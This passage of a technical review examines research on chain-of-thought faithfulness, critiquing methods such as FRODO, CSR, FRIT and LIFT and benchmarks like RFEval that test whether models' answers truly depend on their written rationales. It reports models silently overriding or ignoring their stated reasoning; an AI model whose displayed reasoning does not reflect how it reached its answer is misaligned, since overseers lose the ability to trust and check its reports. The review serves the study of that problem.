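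The yes-or-no questions have the same problem. One is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. It could, since the distance is 7,670 km and the bird can fly at least 15,000 km. The altered rationale is that the albatross could not make the flight *if* the distance were more than 15,000 km. Llama-3-70B still answered yes, which is right, because the rationale does not put the distance above 15,000 km. Paul and colleagues mark this answer as a failure and GPT-4's switch to "no" as a success.

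A low indirect effect can therefore mean that a model ignored its rationale or that it read the rationale and rejected it. Better models should reject bad rationales more often, so their indirect effect could fall even if they relied on good rationales as much as before. This may partly explain why the paper found smaller indirect effects in more capable models on some tasks.

### Intervention tests on newer models

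Han, Lee and Do (2026) deal with this problem in *RFEval* by distinguishing between silent and open corrections. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in areas ranging from code to law. They then pasted each argument at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight reasoning models and let each model continue.

A model must meet two conditions to count as faithful. Its reasoning and answer must agree throughout, unless later text points out what was wrong with the earlier text. The flawed argument must also change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer. Han and colleagues count only cases where the flawed argument contradicts the conclusion the model reaches without it.

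By this measure, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness scores ranged from 73% for Qwen3-32B to 26% for Magistral-Small, and were lowest on code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). Most of the unfaithful cases were failures of agreement, in which a model abandoned the flawed argument, or its own reasoning, without explaining why. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more occasions to repair errors silently in maths and code because they have to repair an error before they can finish. So newer models still override bad steps in maths, as GPT-4 did, but often don't mention it.

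The definition still counts some explicit corrections as unfaithful. If a model identifies the flaw, explains it and returns to its usual answer, it meets the first condition but fails the second, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Failures of the second condition were less common, so this problem affects the scores less than it affected GPT-4's scores in 2024.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They attribute the drop to the reward, which covers only format and the final answer, so a silent correction is not penalized. The result resembles the earlier comparison between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, although the measures and training methods differ. Reinforcement learning does not always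 have this effect, since a version of MiMo-7B trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 59%.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) replaced free text with structures that determine the answer by a fixed rule. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade follows from the items' weights. If an item's mark is changed, there is exactly one correct new grade. They checked whether each model's answer agreed with its own structure and then, after the structure was edited, whether the model's answer agreed with the edited version.

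They tested 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Requiring agreement both times lowered the average score by about 18 percentage points on chemistry grading and about 24 on fact-checking and on predicting the output of short programs. The drop was only 7 points on checking statements against tables, but on that task the models' answers often disagreed with their own structures to begin with.

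The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. When predicting program outputs, it agreed with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but with both the original and the edited trace in only 16%. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 13%. Somov and colleagues think that capable models skip the trace and work out the output from the program itself. This reintroduces the problem of self-correction, because the edit changes a value in the trace but not the program. A model that ignores the edit may therefore give the program's correct output. Telling two 8-billion-parameter models to prioritize the edited trace raised their scores by at most 3 points on this task.

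The gap nearly disappeared when the models passed the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. But with the tool, a model only has to copy the structure correctly, and ordinary software computes the answer from it. This reliably makes the answer depend on the structure, but it requires such a rule, and few open-ended questions have one.

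In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of five models rather than text. They removed internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a rationale, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell much further than when they removed the same number of other active features, which they interpret as evidence of faithfulness. However, they included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a rationale. Features that encode the answer would be active in both cases, and removing them would lower its probability even if the rationale had no influence. The important shared features also did not always correspond to anything mentioned in the rationale.

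All these tests examined models that had not been specifically trained to make their answers depend on their rationales. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to enforce faithfulness by penalising unfaithful reasoning. The models' answers were still often causally independent of the rationales' content, which suggests that training has to target the link between rationale and answer as well as the rationale's text.

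### One model to write and another to answer

FRODO uses two small models. One generates a rationale, and the other takes the question and the rationale as input and generates the answer. Paul and colleagues built most versions from T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters, and also tried Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The correct rationales came from GPT-3. To get incorrect ones, Paul and colleagues prompted a large model with a few hand-written examples. Some were counterfactual rationales, which lead to a different answer, and others were irrelevant ones, which state facts that don't help. The writer first learns to imitate the correct rationales through supervised fine-tuning, then learns to prefer them over the incorrect ones through DPO. The reference model for DPO is the writer after supervised fine-tuning, and β is 0.25.

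Paul and colleagues describe this as an implicit causal reward, but the DPO loss does not measure how the answerer responds to a rationale. It trains the writer to produce correct rationales, which should help accuracy but does not ensure that answers depend on them. Later work ranks the rationales in each pair by a faithfulness score instead.

The training for dependence happens in the answerer, which minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

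L = λ₁ L(answer) + λ₂ L(counterfactual) + λ₃ L(margin)

L(answer) = −log P(y⁺ | x, r⁺)

L(counterfactual) = −log P(y⁻ | x, r⁻)

L(margin) = max(0, t · IE + m)

IE = h(x, r⁺, y⁺) − h(x, r⁻, y⁺)

Here x is the question, r⁺ is a correct rationale, and r⁻ is a counterfactual one. The correct answer is y⁺, and y⁻ is the answer that r⁻ supports. The function h is a logit, the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability. The label t and the margin m are both 1. The answerer never trains on the irrelevant rationales.

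In the earlier example, the question was whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. The counterfactual rationale used in training describes Poseidon correctly but calls Vulcan the god of the sea. The answer loss trains the answerer to say "no" after the correct rationale, and the counterfactual loss, as in SCOTT, trains it to say "yes" after the false one. The margin loss compares the score of "no" after each rationale.

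In the measurement on the twelve models, the swapped rationale came from a different question, and everything in it about Poseidon and Neptune could be true. In training, the swapped rationale is about the original question and contains a falsehood. The quantity FRODO calls IE is therefore not quite the indirect effect that Paul and colleagues measured, although both compare the same answer under two rationales.

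Using two models partly answers the objection that SCOTT trains a model to follow bad reasoning, because an answerer that follows its rationales does less harm if the writer rarely makes mistakes. But DPO improved the writer only slightly. In a sample of 100 rationales that the researchers read, the relevant share rose from 74% to 77% on QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions about relationships such as weight and speed, and from 54% to 59% on OpenBookQA. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Of the errors that remained after DPO, 40% were invalid steps that led to wrong answers.

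A correct answer can also come from a dubious rationale. When asked whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, the writer trained with DPO generated a rationale that the game was discontinued in the 1990s. The answerer's "no" fits this rationale and is correct according to the dataset, but the rationale appears to be false, since the dataset's own facts include a new edition in 2007.

### The sign of the margin loss

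The margin loss as printed would have the opposite of its intended effect. With t and m both equal to 1, the loss is max(0, IE + 1), and training can reduce it by lowering IE to −1. At that point, the correct answer scores higher after the false rationale than after the correct one. The preprint's version has the same sign but uses log-probabilities instead of logits.

The intended loss is almost certainly max(0, 1 − IE). Paul and colleagues write that they want to maximise the margin between the good and bad examples, which means raising IE. The usual form of this loss also has a minus sign. In the widely used software library PyTorch, PyTorch's *MarginRankingLoss* is

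max(0, −t (a − b) + m)

where t = 1 means that a should be larger than b. Putting the two logits in place of a and b gives the corrected version. The results point the same way, since removing the margin loss lowered the indirect effect on StrategyQA from 39.9 to 36.2. If the loss had been pushing the effect down, removing it should have raised it.

Suppose the logit for the correct answer is 4.0 after the correct rationale and 3.5 after the false one, so IE is 0.5. The corrected loss is 0.5 and reaches zero when the gap grows to 1. The printed loss is 1.5, and the model could lower it to 1 by making the two scores equal, which amounts to ignoring the rationale.

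The margin loss overlaps with the other two losses. When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", training the answerer to say "yes" after the false rationale already makes "no" less likely after that rationale, and the answer loss makes "no" more likely after the correct one. The margin loss also widens the gap between these two probabilities, but only until it reaches a set margin.

### Accuracy

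The main comparison is with the same two-model setup trained by plain imitation, in which the writer learns to copy GPT-3's rationales and the answerer learns from the ordinary answer loss. Each table cell gives accuracy with plain imitation, then with FRODO.

| Base model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 | 5.0 |
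| T5-3B | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 | 9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 | 3.7 |

FRODO was more accurate in all sixteen comparisons. Paul and colleagues state that its average gains for T5-large were 4.1 points over plain imitation and 3 over MARIO, a rival method that uses several rewards to improve rationales, but their results give 5.0 and 3.8. Another rival, Rainier, beat MARIO on OpenBookQA with 69.7%, half a point below FRODO.

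FRODO's 17-point gain for T5-3B on StrategyQA looks too large. The imitation baseline scored 65.1% on StrategyQA after training on it, but 67.6% after training on OpenBookQA. A model should normally do better on a dataset it was trained on, so something probably went wrong with the baseline trained on StrategyQA. The gains of 2.1 points for Llama-2-7B and 3.7 points for Mistral-7B are more plausible estimates of what FRODO adds.

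Gains on unfamiliar data were smaller. FRODO raised T5-3B's accuracy on StrategyQA from 67.6% to 69.4% after training on OpenBookQA, and from 53.2% to 56.2% after training on QASC. The latter score is not far above guessing, since the questions are yes-or-no. The two gains average 2.4 points, slightly less than the 2.6 that Paul and colleagues state. With training on StrategyQA, accuracy on the questions about cause and effect rose from 51.0% to 53.2%.

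FRODO also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 17.8% to 21.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 40.4% to 44.6% for Mistral-7B, despite the concern that training on false rationales might do more damage in maths. This is some evidence that counterfactual training does not generally conflict with step-by-step calculation, though SCOTT had done badly on BIG-Bench Hard in Dai and colleagues' test. Using separate models to write the rationale and to answer may have helped, because the model that writes the rationale never learns to produce the false steps.

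Paul and colleagues removed FRODO's components one at a time from the T5-large version. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 points without DPO, 3.1 without the counterfactual loss and 2.8 without the margin loss. The two losses that train the answerer therefore each contributed more than DPO, which trains the rationale writer. These results don't establish that the answerer's greater dependence on the rationale caused the gain, since the two losses also gave it additional text about each question. A fair control would have added the same amount of correct text.

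### Whether the answers depend more on the rationales

To test whether answers depended on rationales, Paul and colleagues gave the trained answerers GPT-4's rationales and measured the controlled indirect effect. They call this robustness, meaning that the model changes its answer when the rationale changes. Robustness usually means nearly the opposite, that a model's answer stays the same despite misleading input.

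| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Plain imitation | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

The effect rose by 7.7 points on StrategyQA and 2.0 on QuaRel. The average of these is about 4.9, but the paper reports 4.5. The counterfactual loss accounts for most of the increase. Without it, the effect on QuaRel was slightly lower than with plain imitation.

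Much of this increase may reflect higher accuracy, since a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. With T5-3B on StrategyQA, the indirect effect was 49% of the model's accuracy both with plain imitation (32.2 out of 65.1) and with FRODO (39.9 out of 82.1). On QuaRel, it was 35% with plain imitation and 33% with FRODO. By this calculation, the share of correct answers lost did not rise. The calculation is approximate, because the accuracies were measured with rationales from the small writer models and the effects with rationales from GPT-4. If both answering models were about equally accurate with GPT-4's rationales, the increase in dependence would be real. Counting how often individual answers changed would show whether dependence increased.

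The test also closely resembles training. The counterfactual loss teaches the answerer to switch its answer when a rationale supports the other option, and the test counts how often it does so. The questions are new and GPT-4 wrote the rationales, so a good score shows that this behavior carries over to new material. The test doesn't measure how the answerer responds to a missing step or a single error in the middle of a rationale, both of which Lanham and colleagues had already tested.

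An answerer could also pass the test by copying the answer from the rationale. Paul and colleagues note that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that the imitation baseline learns to copy it. One of GPT-3's rationales for QuaRel ends with "Thus, the cars that weighed less moved faster", which repeats the correct option. If counterfactual rationales end the same way, FRODO's losses reward copying, as SCOTT's may have done. Removing the final sentence of each rationale before the test would have helped to distinguish copying from reasoning.

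Paul and colleagues also report LAS on StrategyQA with T5-3B, where FRODO scored 35.4, plain imitation 31.3 and SCOTT 29.4. As in the SCOTT paper, their formula does not adjust for leaked answers, so FRODO's higher score may partly reflect rationales that state the answer more clearly.

Somov and colleagues later trained for dependence more directly. For each edited structure, they paired a response that followed the edit with one that ignored it, and used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer the first. On chemistry grading, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B's answers matched the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, that share went from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. A model can therefore become much more accurate during training for dependence without becoming more dependent, so FRODO's accuracy gains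 are not evidence that its answers rely more on the rationales.

FRODO also needs more data and compute than plain imitation. Every correct rationale needs a counterfactual and an irrelevant one to go with it, which for OpenBookQA meant 20,138 of each. The writer goes through two stages of training, and DPO alone took about eight hours on one GPU, compared with about four for ordinary training of the small models. These requirements were modest for models of this size. A larger obstacle was that another model had to write the false rationales in advance, so the answerer learned from that model's mistakes rather than the ones its own writer would make.

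## 2025: training a model on edits to its own reasoning

In September 2025, two teams released methods that replace FRODO's separate models with a single model trained on altered versions of its own rationales. The model reasons and answers as usual, an automatic procedure changes a step, and training then depends on what happens to the answer. These methods don't need a larger model to write false rationales, and the training text is close to what the model normally writes. However, a single model trained to follow flawed reasoning may also do so when writing its own rationales, a risk that FRODO's separate rationale writer guarded against.

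### Penalising an answer that stays the same

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR). They revised the paper later that month and again in January 2026, when it became *Causal Consistency Regularization* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025). Each training step has four parts:

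1. The model writes a rationale r and an answer to a question x.
2. A program changes an operator in the rationale, such as a plus sign, to give an altered rationale r′.
3. The model reads the question with r′ and assigns probabilities to the possible answers again.
4. The loss compares these probabilities with the ones the model assigned after the intact rationale.

In one of the paper's examples, Sarah has 12 apples and gives away 4, "so she has 12 - 4 = 8 apples left". The program changes only the minus sign to a plus, so the altered rationale reads "12 + 4 = 8".

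The full loss is

L = −log P(y\* | x, r) − λ D

where y\* is the correct answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ P(y | x, r) log [ P(y | x, r) / P(y | x, r′) ]

The sum covers every possible answer y, and D is zero if the edit leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. The constant λ, usually 0.5, sets the weight of the new term. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. If the probability is still 0.9 after the edit, D is 0 and the loss is 0.11. If it falls to 0.3, D is 0.79 and the loss drops to −0.29.

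D has no upper limit, so the model can always lower its loss by becoming more certain that its original answer is wrong. If the probability in this example fell to 0.001, D would be 5.9. The pressure also grows as training succeeds, because the gradient on the answer's raw score after the edit is proportional to the gap between the two probabilities. That gap is 0.01 for a model that goes from 0.9 to 0.89 and 0.6 for one that goes from 0.9 to 0.3. A model that ignores its rationale completely gets no gradient from this term.

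The loss also doesn't specify what the new answer should be. After reading that 12 + 4 = 8, a model gains as much by switching to 3 as by switching to 16. It could therefore learn to change its answer whenever it finds a false equation and otherwise answer from the question. The false equation would work like SCOTT's Counterfactual marker, as a signal to start using the rationale. Such a model would do well on both parts of the loss and still ignore its rationale in ordinary use, when the equations are usually right.

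Shihab and colleagues offer a proof that, with a large enough λ, training makes the model rely on its reasoning instead of shortcuts. In one step, they state that the new term has no gradient with respect to the shortcut. If so, only the ordinary loss acts on the shortcut, and that loss reinforces it as long as it leads to correct answers. The proof therefore doesn't show why the shortcut would disappear.

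### Choosing what to change

The edits depend on the subject, and later versions of the method use a wider range of them.

| Subject | Edits |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Swap +, −, × and ÷ |
| Logical deduction | Swap "is" and "is not", invert a rule, drop a premise |
| Planning with blocks | Swap "pickup" and "putdown" |
| Questions that draw on several documents | Replace the name that links two documents, negate a relation, insert a distracting sentence |
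| Code | Change < to <=, swap an arithmetic sign, change a variable |

The first version picked one operator at random. In the revision, a small network chooses one to three edits, and an automatic checker checks that the original rationale was valid and the altered one is not. For code, at least one test of the program must fail. If an edit doesn't pass the check, training skips the new term for that example.

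The editing network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for turning a valid rationale into an invalid one, a smaller reward for edits that produce a large D, and a penalty for long edits. On maths problems, it made 72% of its edits in the last 30% of the reasoning. Errors there affect the answer most directly, so late edits are an effective way to get the reward, but they give the model less practice at depending on earlier steps. Shihab and colleagues also found that the method works less well on rationales of more than eight steps.

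The full procedure added 92.5% to training time, although the first version of the paper describes the overhead as one extra forward pass. A faster variant added 8.7%. It starts with the ordinary loss alone, adds the new term later, and computes that term only for the last 30% of operations in each rationale. On GSM8K, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, ordinary fine-tuning took 135 GPU-hours, the faster variant 147 and the full procedure 259. The faster variant lost only about one point of measured faithfulness, but the measure may under-penalize failures in the early steps that this variant leaves out.

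Shihab and colleagues also write that they don't need to store intermediate values from the pass over the altered rationale. But adjusting how the model responds to the alteration requires storing those values or recomputing them. Otherwise, training could change only the model's response to the intact rationale, which would be unlikely to produce the results they report, so their description is probably incomplete.

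### Sensitivity to bad edits and harmless ones

Shihab and colleagues measure faithfulness with counterfactual outcome sensitivity (COS). They take the questions a model answered correctly, alter each rationale, and calculate the share of answers that change. Because COS covers only these questions, it avoids one problem with Paul and colleagues' indirect effect, which can rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

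Shihab and colleagues state that COS uses the same type of edit as the training. To check that the model had not simply become unstable, they also paraphrased the rationales and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The table gives the first version's results for Llama-2 models as percentages, with the paraphrasing score inverted to show how often the answer changed. Process supervision here means fine-tuning on rationales with human-annotated correct steps.

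| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Changed by a bad edit (COS) | Changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 75.4 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| | Process supervision | 76.1 | 55.7 | 14.6 |
| | CSR | 74.8 | 88.6 | 7.5 |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | Ordinary | 81.2 | 24.8 | 19.9 |
| | Process supervision | 82.5 | 61.2 | 11.7 |
| | CSR | 80.1 | 91.4 | 5.7 |
| Blocks World (planning) | Ordinary | 68.5 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
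| | Process supervision | 70.1 | 49.5 | 17.9 |
| | CSR | 66.9 | 82.3 | 9.2 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models changed their answers about as often after a harmless paraphrase as after a reversed operator, so their COS of around 20% may be mostly noise. After CSR, they changed their answers for nearly all the bad edits and few of the paraphrases, which is good evidence against general instability. They could still be looking for false equations, though, since a paraphrase should leave the equations intact.

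Process supervision, which uses no altered rationales, produced about half of CSR's gain in COS on each dataset. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points, while CSR lowered it by 0.6 to 1.6. Good rationales alone may therefore make answers much more dependent on reasoning, but people have to supply or check them. Akter and colleagues say CSR's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning and process supervision is up to 70 percentage points, but the largest gains in the table above are 67.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning and 32.9 over process supervision.

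Shihab and colleagues also tested types of edit that the model had not seen in training. After training on edits to arithmetic signs, the model changed its answer in 71% of cases when they altered comparisons and 64% when they altered words such as "all" and "some", compared with 12% and 9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that the model responds only to false equations, since swapping "all" and "some" doesn't make an equation false.

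Sensitivity transferred less well to new questions than to a new type of edit. A model trained on GSM8K had a COS of 49% on SVAMP, another set of short arithmetic problems, compared with 28% for ordinary fine-tuning. That gain of 21 points is about a third of the gain on GSM8K. The weaker transfer is odd because the two sets of problems are similar. One possible reason is that the model learned something about how GSM8K's rationales usually look.

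The gain is also smaller where logical operators are harder to define. It was 39 points on questions about biomedical research and 17 on questions that required the model to retrieve documents first. In clinical text, Shihab and colleagues judged that only 65% of the words their method identified as operators influenced the answer.

Raising λ improves COS only up to a point. With the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, COS rose from 45% at λ = 0.1 to 85% at 0.5, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.5%. At λ = 1, accuracy fell to 76.8% and COS to 79%. A term whose influence on training grows as its objective is met could plausibly have this effect.

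All these results need independent replication. The accuracies are surprisingly high for Llama-2, since Paul and colleagues reached only 21.1% on GSM8K using FRODO with the 7-billion-parameter version. According to the revision, the code will be released only once the paper is accepted.

### Twelve dollars or 28

Shihab and colleagues illustrate their success with a question about Jessie, who has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. The correct rationale is that Jessie spent 8 dollars and has 20 − 8 = 12 left. They change the last step to 20 + 8 = 12. The model with ordinary training still answers 12, while the one trained with CSR answers 28.

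The second answer depends on the sign in the rationale. It also follows the altered calculation, although COS doesn't require that. But the answer is wrong, and almost everything else in the question and rationale supports 12. The question asks how much money Jessie has left, the rationale says that Jessie spent 8 dollars, and even the altered equation ends in 12. The ordinary model may have copied the 12 without reading the sign, or treated the plus as a mistake. COS counts both as failures, just as Paul and colleagues' tests counted GPT-4's corrections against it.

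CSR also leaves less room for correction than those tests did, because the model has to answer immediately after the altered rationale. The model can lower the new loss term only by moving away from the original answer.

### FRIT: rationales in which every step matters

*FRIT* (Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues, 2025) tests a rationale one step at a time. It replaces a step with an unrelated fact, deletes everything after it and has the model write the rest again. If the answer changes, the step counts as causally important.

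The replacements come from 250,000 Wikidata facts and 100,000 simple sums. A program groups the facts by topic, finds the group closest to the original step and picks a moderately similar fact from it. The model then rewrites the fact in the style of the original step, so that an abrupt change of style doesn't reveal the edit. A step such as "20 − 8 = 12" might become "105 + 106 = 211".

FRIT uses this test to build pairs of rationales for DPO. For the preferred rationale, it tests the model's original steps in order and keeps each one that passes. When a step fails, it deletes that step and the ones after it, has the model write a new ending that leads to the same answer, and tests again. The rejected rationale is the original with one randomly chosen step replaced by an unrelated fact. Both rationales end in the same answer, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to be more accurate.

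The choice of pairs may have weakened the training. Every rejected rationale contains a stray fact, so the model can learn to distinguish the rationales by avoiding stray facts, which it would seldom write anyway. Pairing the preferred rationale with the model's unaltered original, including its unimportant steps, would have targeted the answer's dependence on the rationale more directly.

Whether a step is important depends on the model's current weights, so a pair can become out of date as training changes them. Swaroop and colleagues call this faithfulness drift, a problem that methods with ready-made rationales don't have. They dealt with it by training in three rounds of 480 questions and building new pairs at the start of each round.

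They trained two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and averaged four runs of each test. Each cell in the table gives the figure before training and then after. The last two columns give the share of steps whose replacement changed the answer, first when the later steps were also rewritten and then when they were left in place.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Important steps, rest rewritten | Important steps, rest kept |
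|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | 35.0 → 42.6 | 63.2 → 66.6 | 24.1 → 25.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 96.0 | 32.9 → 33.6 | 8.9 → 10.2 |
| SVAMP | Mistral-7B | 82.0 → 82.2 | 43.9 → 45.4 | 20.1 → 21.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 95.5 → 96.0 | 26.9 → 27.3 | 11.4 → 12.2 |
| StrategyQA | Mistral-7B | 27.4 → 29.8 | 83.9 → 84.7 | 77.2 → 79.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 44.0 → 50.0 | 39.6 → 41.1 | 47.4 → 48.0 |

Every figure rose, but only three of the 18 increases were more than twice their standard error. These were both models' accuracy on GSM8K and Mistral-7B's share of important steps on the same benchmark. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose as a by-product of greater faithfulness. Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K don't fit this explanation, because its accuracy rose by 4.6 points while its share of important steps hardly changed. Practice on questions of the same kind and format could have raised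 its accuracy by itself.

The measure is also noisy. The models generated text with some randomness, so a rewritten ending could lead to a different answer even if the replaced step had no influence. This would happen more often when a model gave similar probabilities to different answers. On StrategyQA, 84% of Mistral-7B's steps counted as important before training, although only 27% of its answers were correct. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get 50%, and many of the model's answers were probably not a clear yes or no. Rewriting the ending after an unaltered step, and subtracting the share of answers that changed, would have removed most of this noise.

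Lanham and colleagues' adding-mistakes test lets the model continue from the error. FRIT's main measure resembles that test more closely than the measure in the last column does, because the last-column measure leaves the later steps in place. Swaroop and colleagues nevertheless attribute the last-column measure to Lanham and colleagues.

### LIFT: from a yes-or-no test to a score

Swaroop and colleagues later reworked the method and renamed it LIFT. It still replaces a step and has the model rewrite the rest, but it now measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

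sᵢ = log p(a | x, r) − log p(a | x, r̃ᵢ)

Here a is the model's original answer, r is its rationale, and r̃ᵢ is the rationale with step i replaced and a new ending. LIFT keeps an altered rationale for training if its score is between 0.5 and 8. The table below applies this range to an answer with an initial probability of 0.9.

| Probability of the original answer afterwards | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
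| 0.88 | 0.02 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2.89 | Yes |
| 0.0002 | 8.41 | No |

The lower limit excludes cases where the edit made little difference. The upper limit presumably excludes endings so disrupted that the original answer became almost impossible.

FRIT used DPO to make the model prefer a rationale without a stray fact, whereas LIFT uses SFT on the altered rationales, including the endings that the model wrote after the bad step. Like FRIT, LIFT retrieves a fact from the collection to replace a step, but it then has the model rewrite that fact to contradict the original step.

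The SFT loss weights tokens differently. The researchers can adjust the weight of the answer, η, to change how much training favours correct answers over dependence. The loss also includes a KL term, which in fine-tuning usually keeps a model close to its starting point so that it doesn't lose other abilities. CSR instead uses the same divergence to push two sets of probabilities apart.

Preparing the examples takes most of the time. A rationale with ten steps requires ten new endings and ten scoring passes. For Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, preparation took about 24 hours on one GPU, while fine-tuning on the resulting 1,000 examples took about 10 minutes.

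### Three ways to score a step

Swaroop and colleagues evaluate LIFT with the score it trains on and two others. The static score replaces a step but leaves the later steps unchanged. The truncation score removes a step and everything after it, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test. Both scores measure the drop in the log-probability of the original answer.

Suppose the question is how many rolls are left after people eat 6 from 3 trays of 12. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 6 = 30", then answers 30. Here is what each score would involve for the first step.

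| Score | What the model reads before answering | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT's own score | "5 × 12 = 60", then a new ending such as "60 − 6 = 54" | 54 |
| Static | "5 × 12 = 60", then "36 − 6 = 30" | 30 |
| Truncation | The question alone | Whatever the model can work out unaided |

The static score is low here because the last step still states the answer, as Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge. A low static score for an early step is therefore weak evidence that the step had no influence. Truncation never shows the model anything false, so the truncation score can't penalise a model for spotting an error. But the score measures the removed steps as a group, so one important step at the end could give every earlier step a high score.

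LIFT improved all three scores. Since it trains only on rewritten endings, the gains in the other two scores suggest that its effect extends beyond the procedure used in training. This is better evidence than FRIT's small changes, or than COS alone would provide for CSR.

All three scores share a weakness because they depend on how confident the model was before the edit. If an edit lowers an answer's logit by 3 relative to the alternative, the answer's log-probability falls by about 0.64 if it led by 3 before the edit, but by almost nothing if it led by 15. Training could therefore raise the scores just by making the model less confident.

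This might partly explain the most extreme example from Swaroop and colleagues, in which every step written by an untrained Qwen3-4B received a score of zero, to 11 digits. They interpret this as a sign that the model had settled on its answer in advance. That may be true, but such an exact zero suggests that the answer's probability was too close to 1 for the measure to register any change.

### What the answer-only baseline controls for

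Swaroop and colleagues compared FRIT with unmodified models, but compared LIFT with models fine-tuned only to give correct answers. The LIFT comparison helps separate the effects of the method from the general effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the expected format. Since both models have practised answering, the difference between them should come from the altered rationales.

The new baseline could also make LIFT look better than it is. Answer-only training does nothing to encourage a model to use its rationale and may even teach it to answer without one. If so, some of the gap between the two models would come from the baseline becoming less dependent on its rationale. CSR's comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which also rewards only the answer, has the same problem. A third model, trained on its own unaltered rationales, would help show how much the edits contribute. The results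 for process supervision suggest that such a model might achieve a good part of the gain without them.

Swaroop and colleagues write that LIFT did not significantly change accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.50 for the baseline and 0.41 with LIFT, a loss of nearly a fifth of its correct answers. Whether chance could explain this drop depends on the number of questions. They mention evaluating 300 to 480 examples per dataset, which would make the drop statistically significant by the usual standard. But nearly all the accuracies they report for different answer weights are multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 questions per dataset. In that case, the drop would be 11 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the test would have been too small to rule out serious harm.

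### The price of dependence

Swaroop and colleagues trained each model with the answer weight at its default value, at half that value and at zero.

| Model | Questions | Score, no answer weight | Score, default | Accuracy, no answer weight | Accuracy, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 2.29 | 1.72 | 24% | 41% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.83 | 0.72 | 66% | 84% |
| | SVAMP | 2.69 | 2.01 | 57% | 69% |
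| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 3.14 | 1.33 | 39% | 87% |
| | StrategyQA | 1.02 | 0.45 | 60% | 91% |
| | SVAMP | 2.02 | 0.98 | 65% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 1.40 | 1.12 | 77% | 90% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 83% | 86% |
| | SVAMP | 1.24 | 0.91 | 87% | 93% |

Removing the answer weight raised the score and lowered accuracy in all nine cases. On GSM8K, editing a step made Qwen3-8B's original answer about 23 times less likely on average without the answer weight, and 4 times less likely with it. But the model answered fewer than half as many questions correctly without the weight. Mistral-7B had both a higher score and higher accuracy on GSM8K at half the default weight (1.86 and 43%), so the default isn't always the best compromise.

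Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who need transparency may accept lower accuracy in exchange for higher faithfulness. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, this would mean accepting wrong answers 61% of the time. The higher faithfulness scores may not reflect much extra transparency, because a model that has become worse at arithmetic may also be less sure of its answers, making them easier to change by editing its reasoning.

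The trade-off is much steeper than the one reported for CSR, perhaps because LIFT trains the model to write text that follows a false step and CSR does not. CSR applies the ordinary loss to the intact rationale and uses the altered one only to compare answers.

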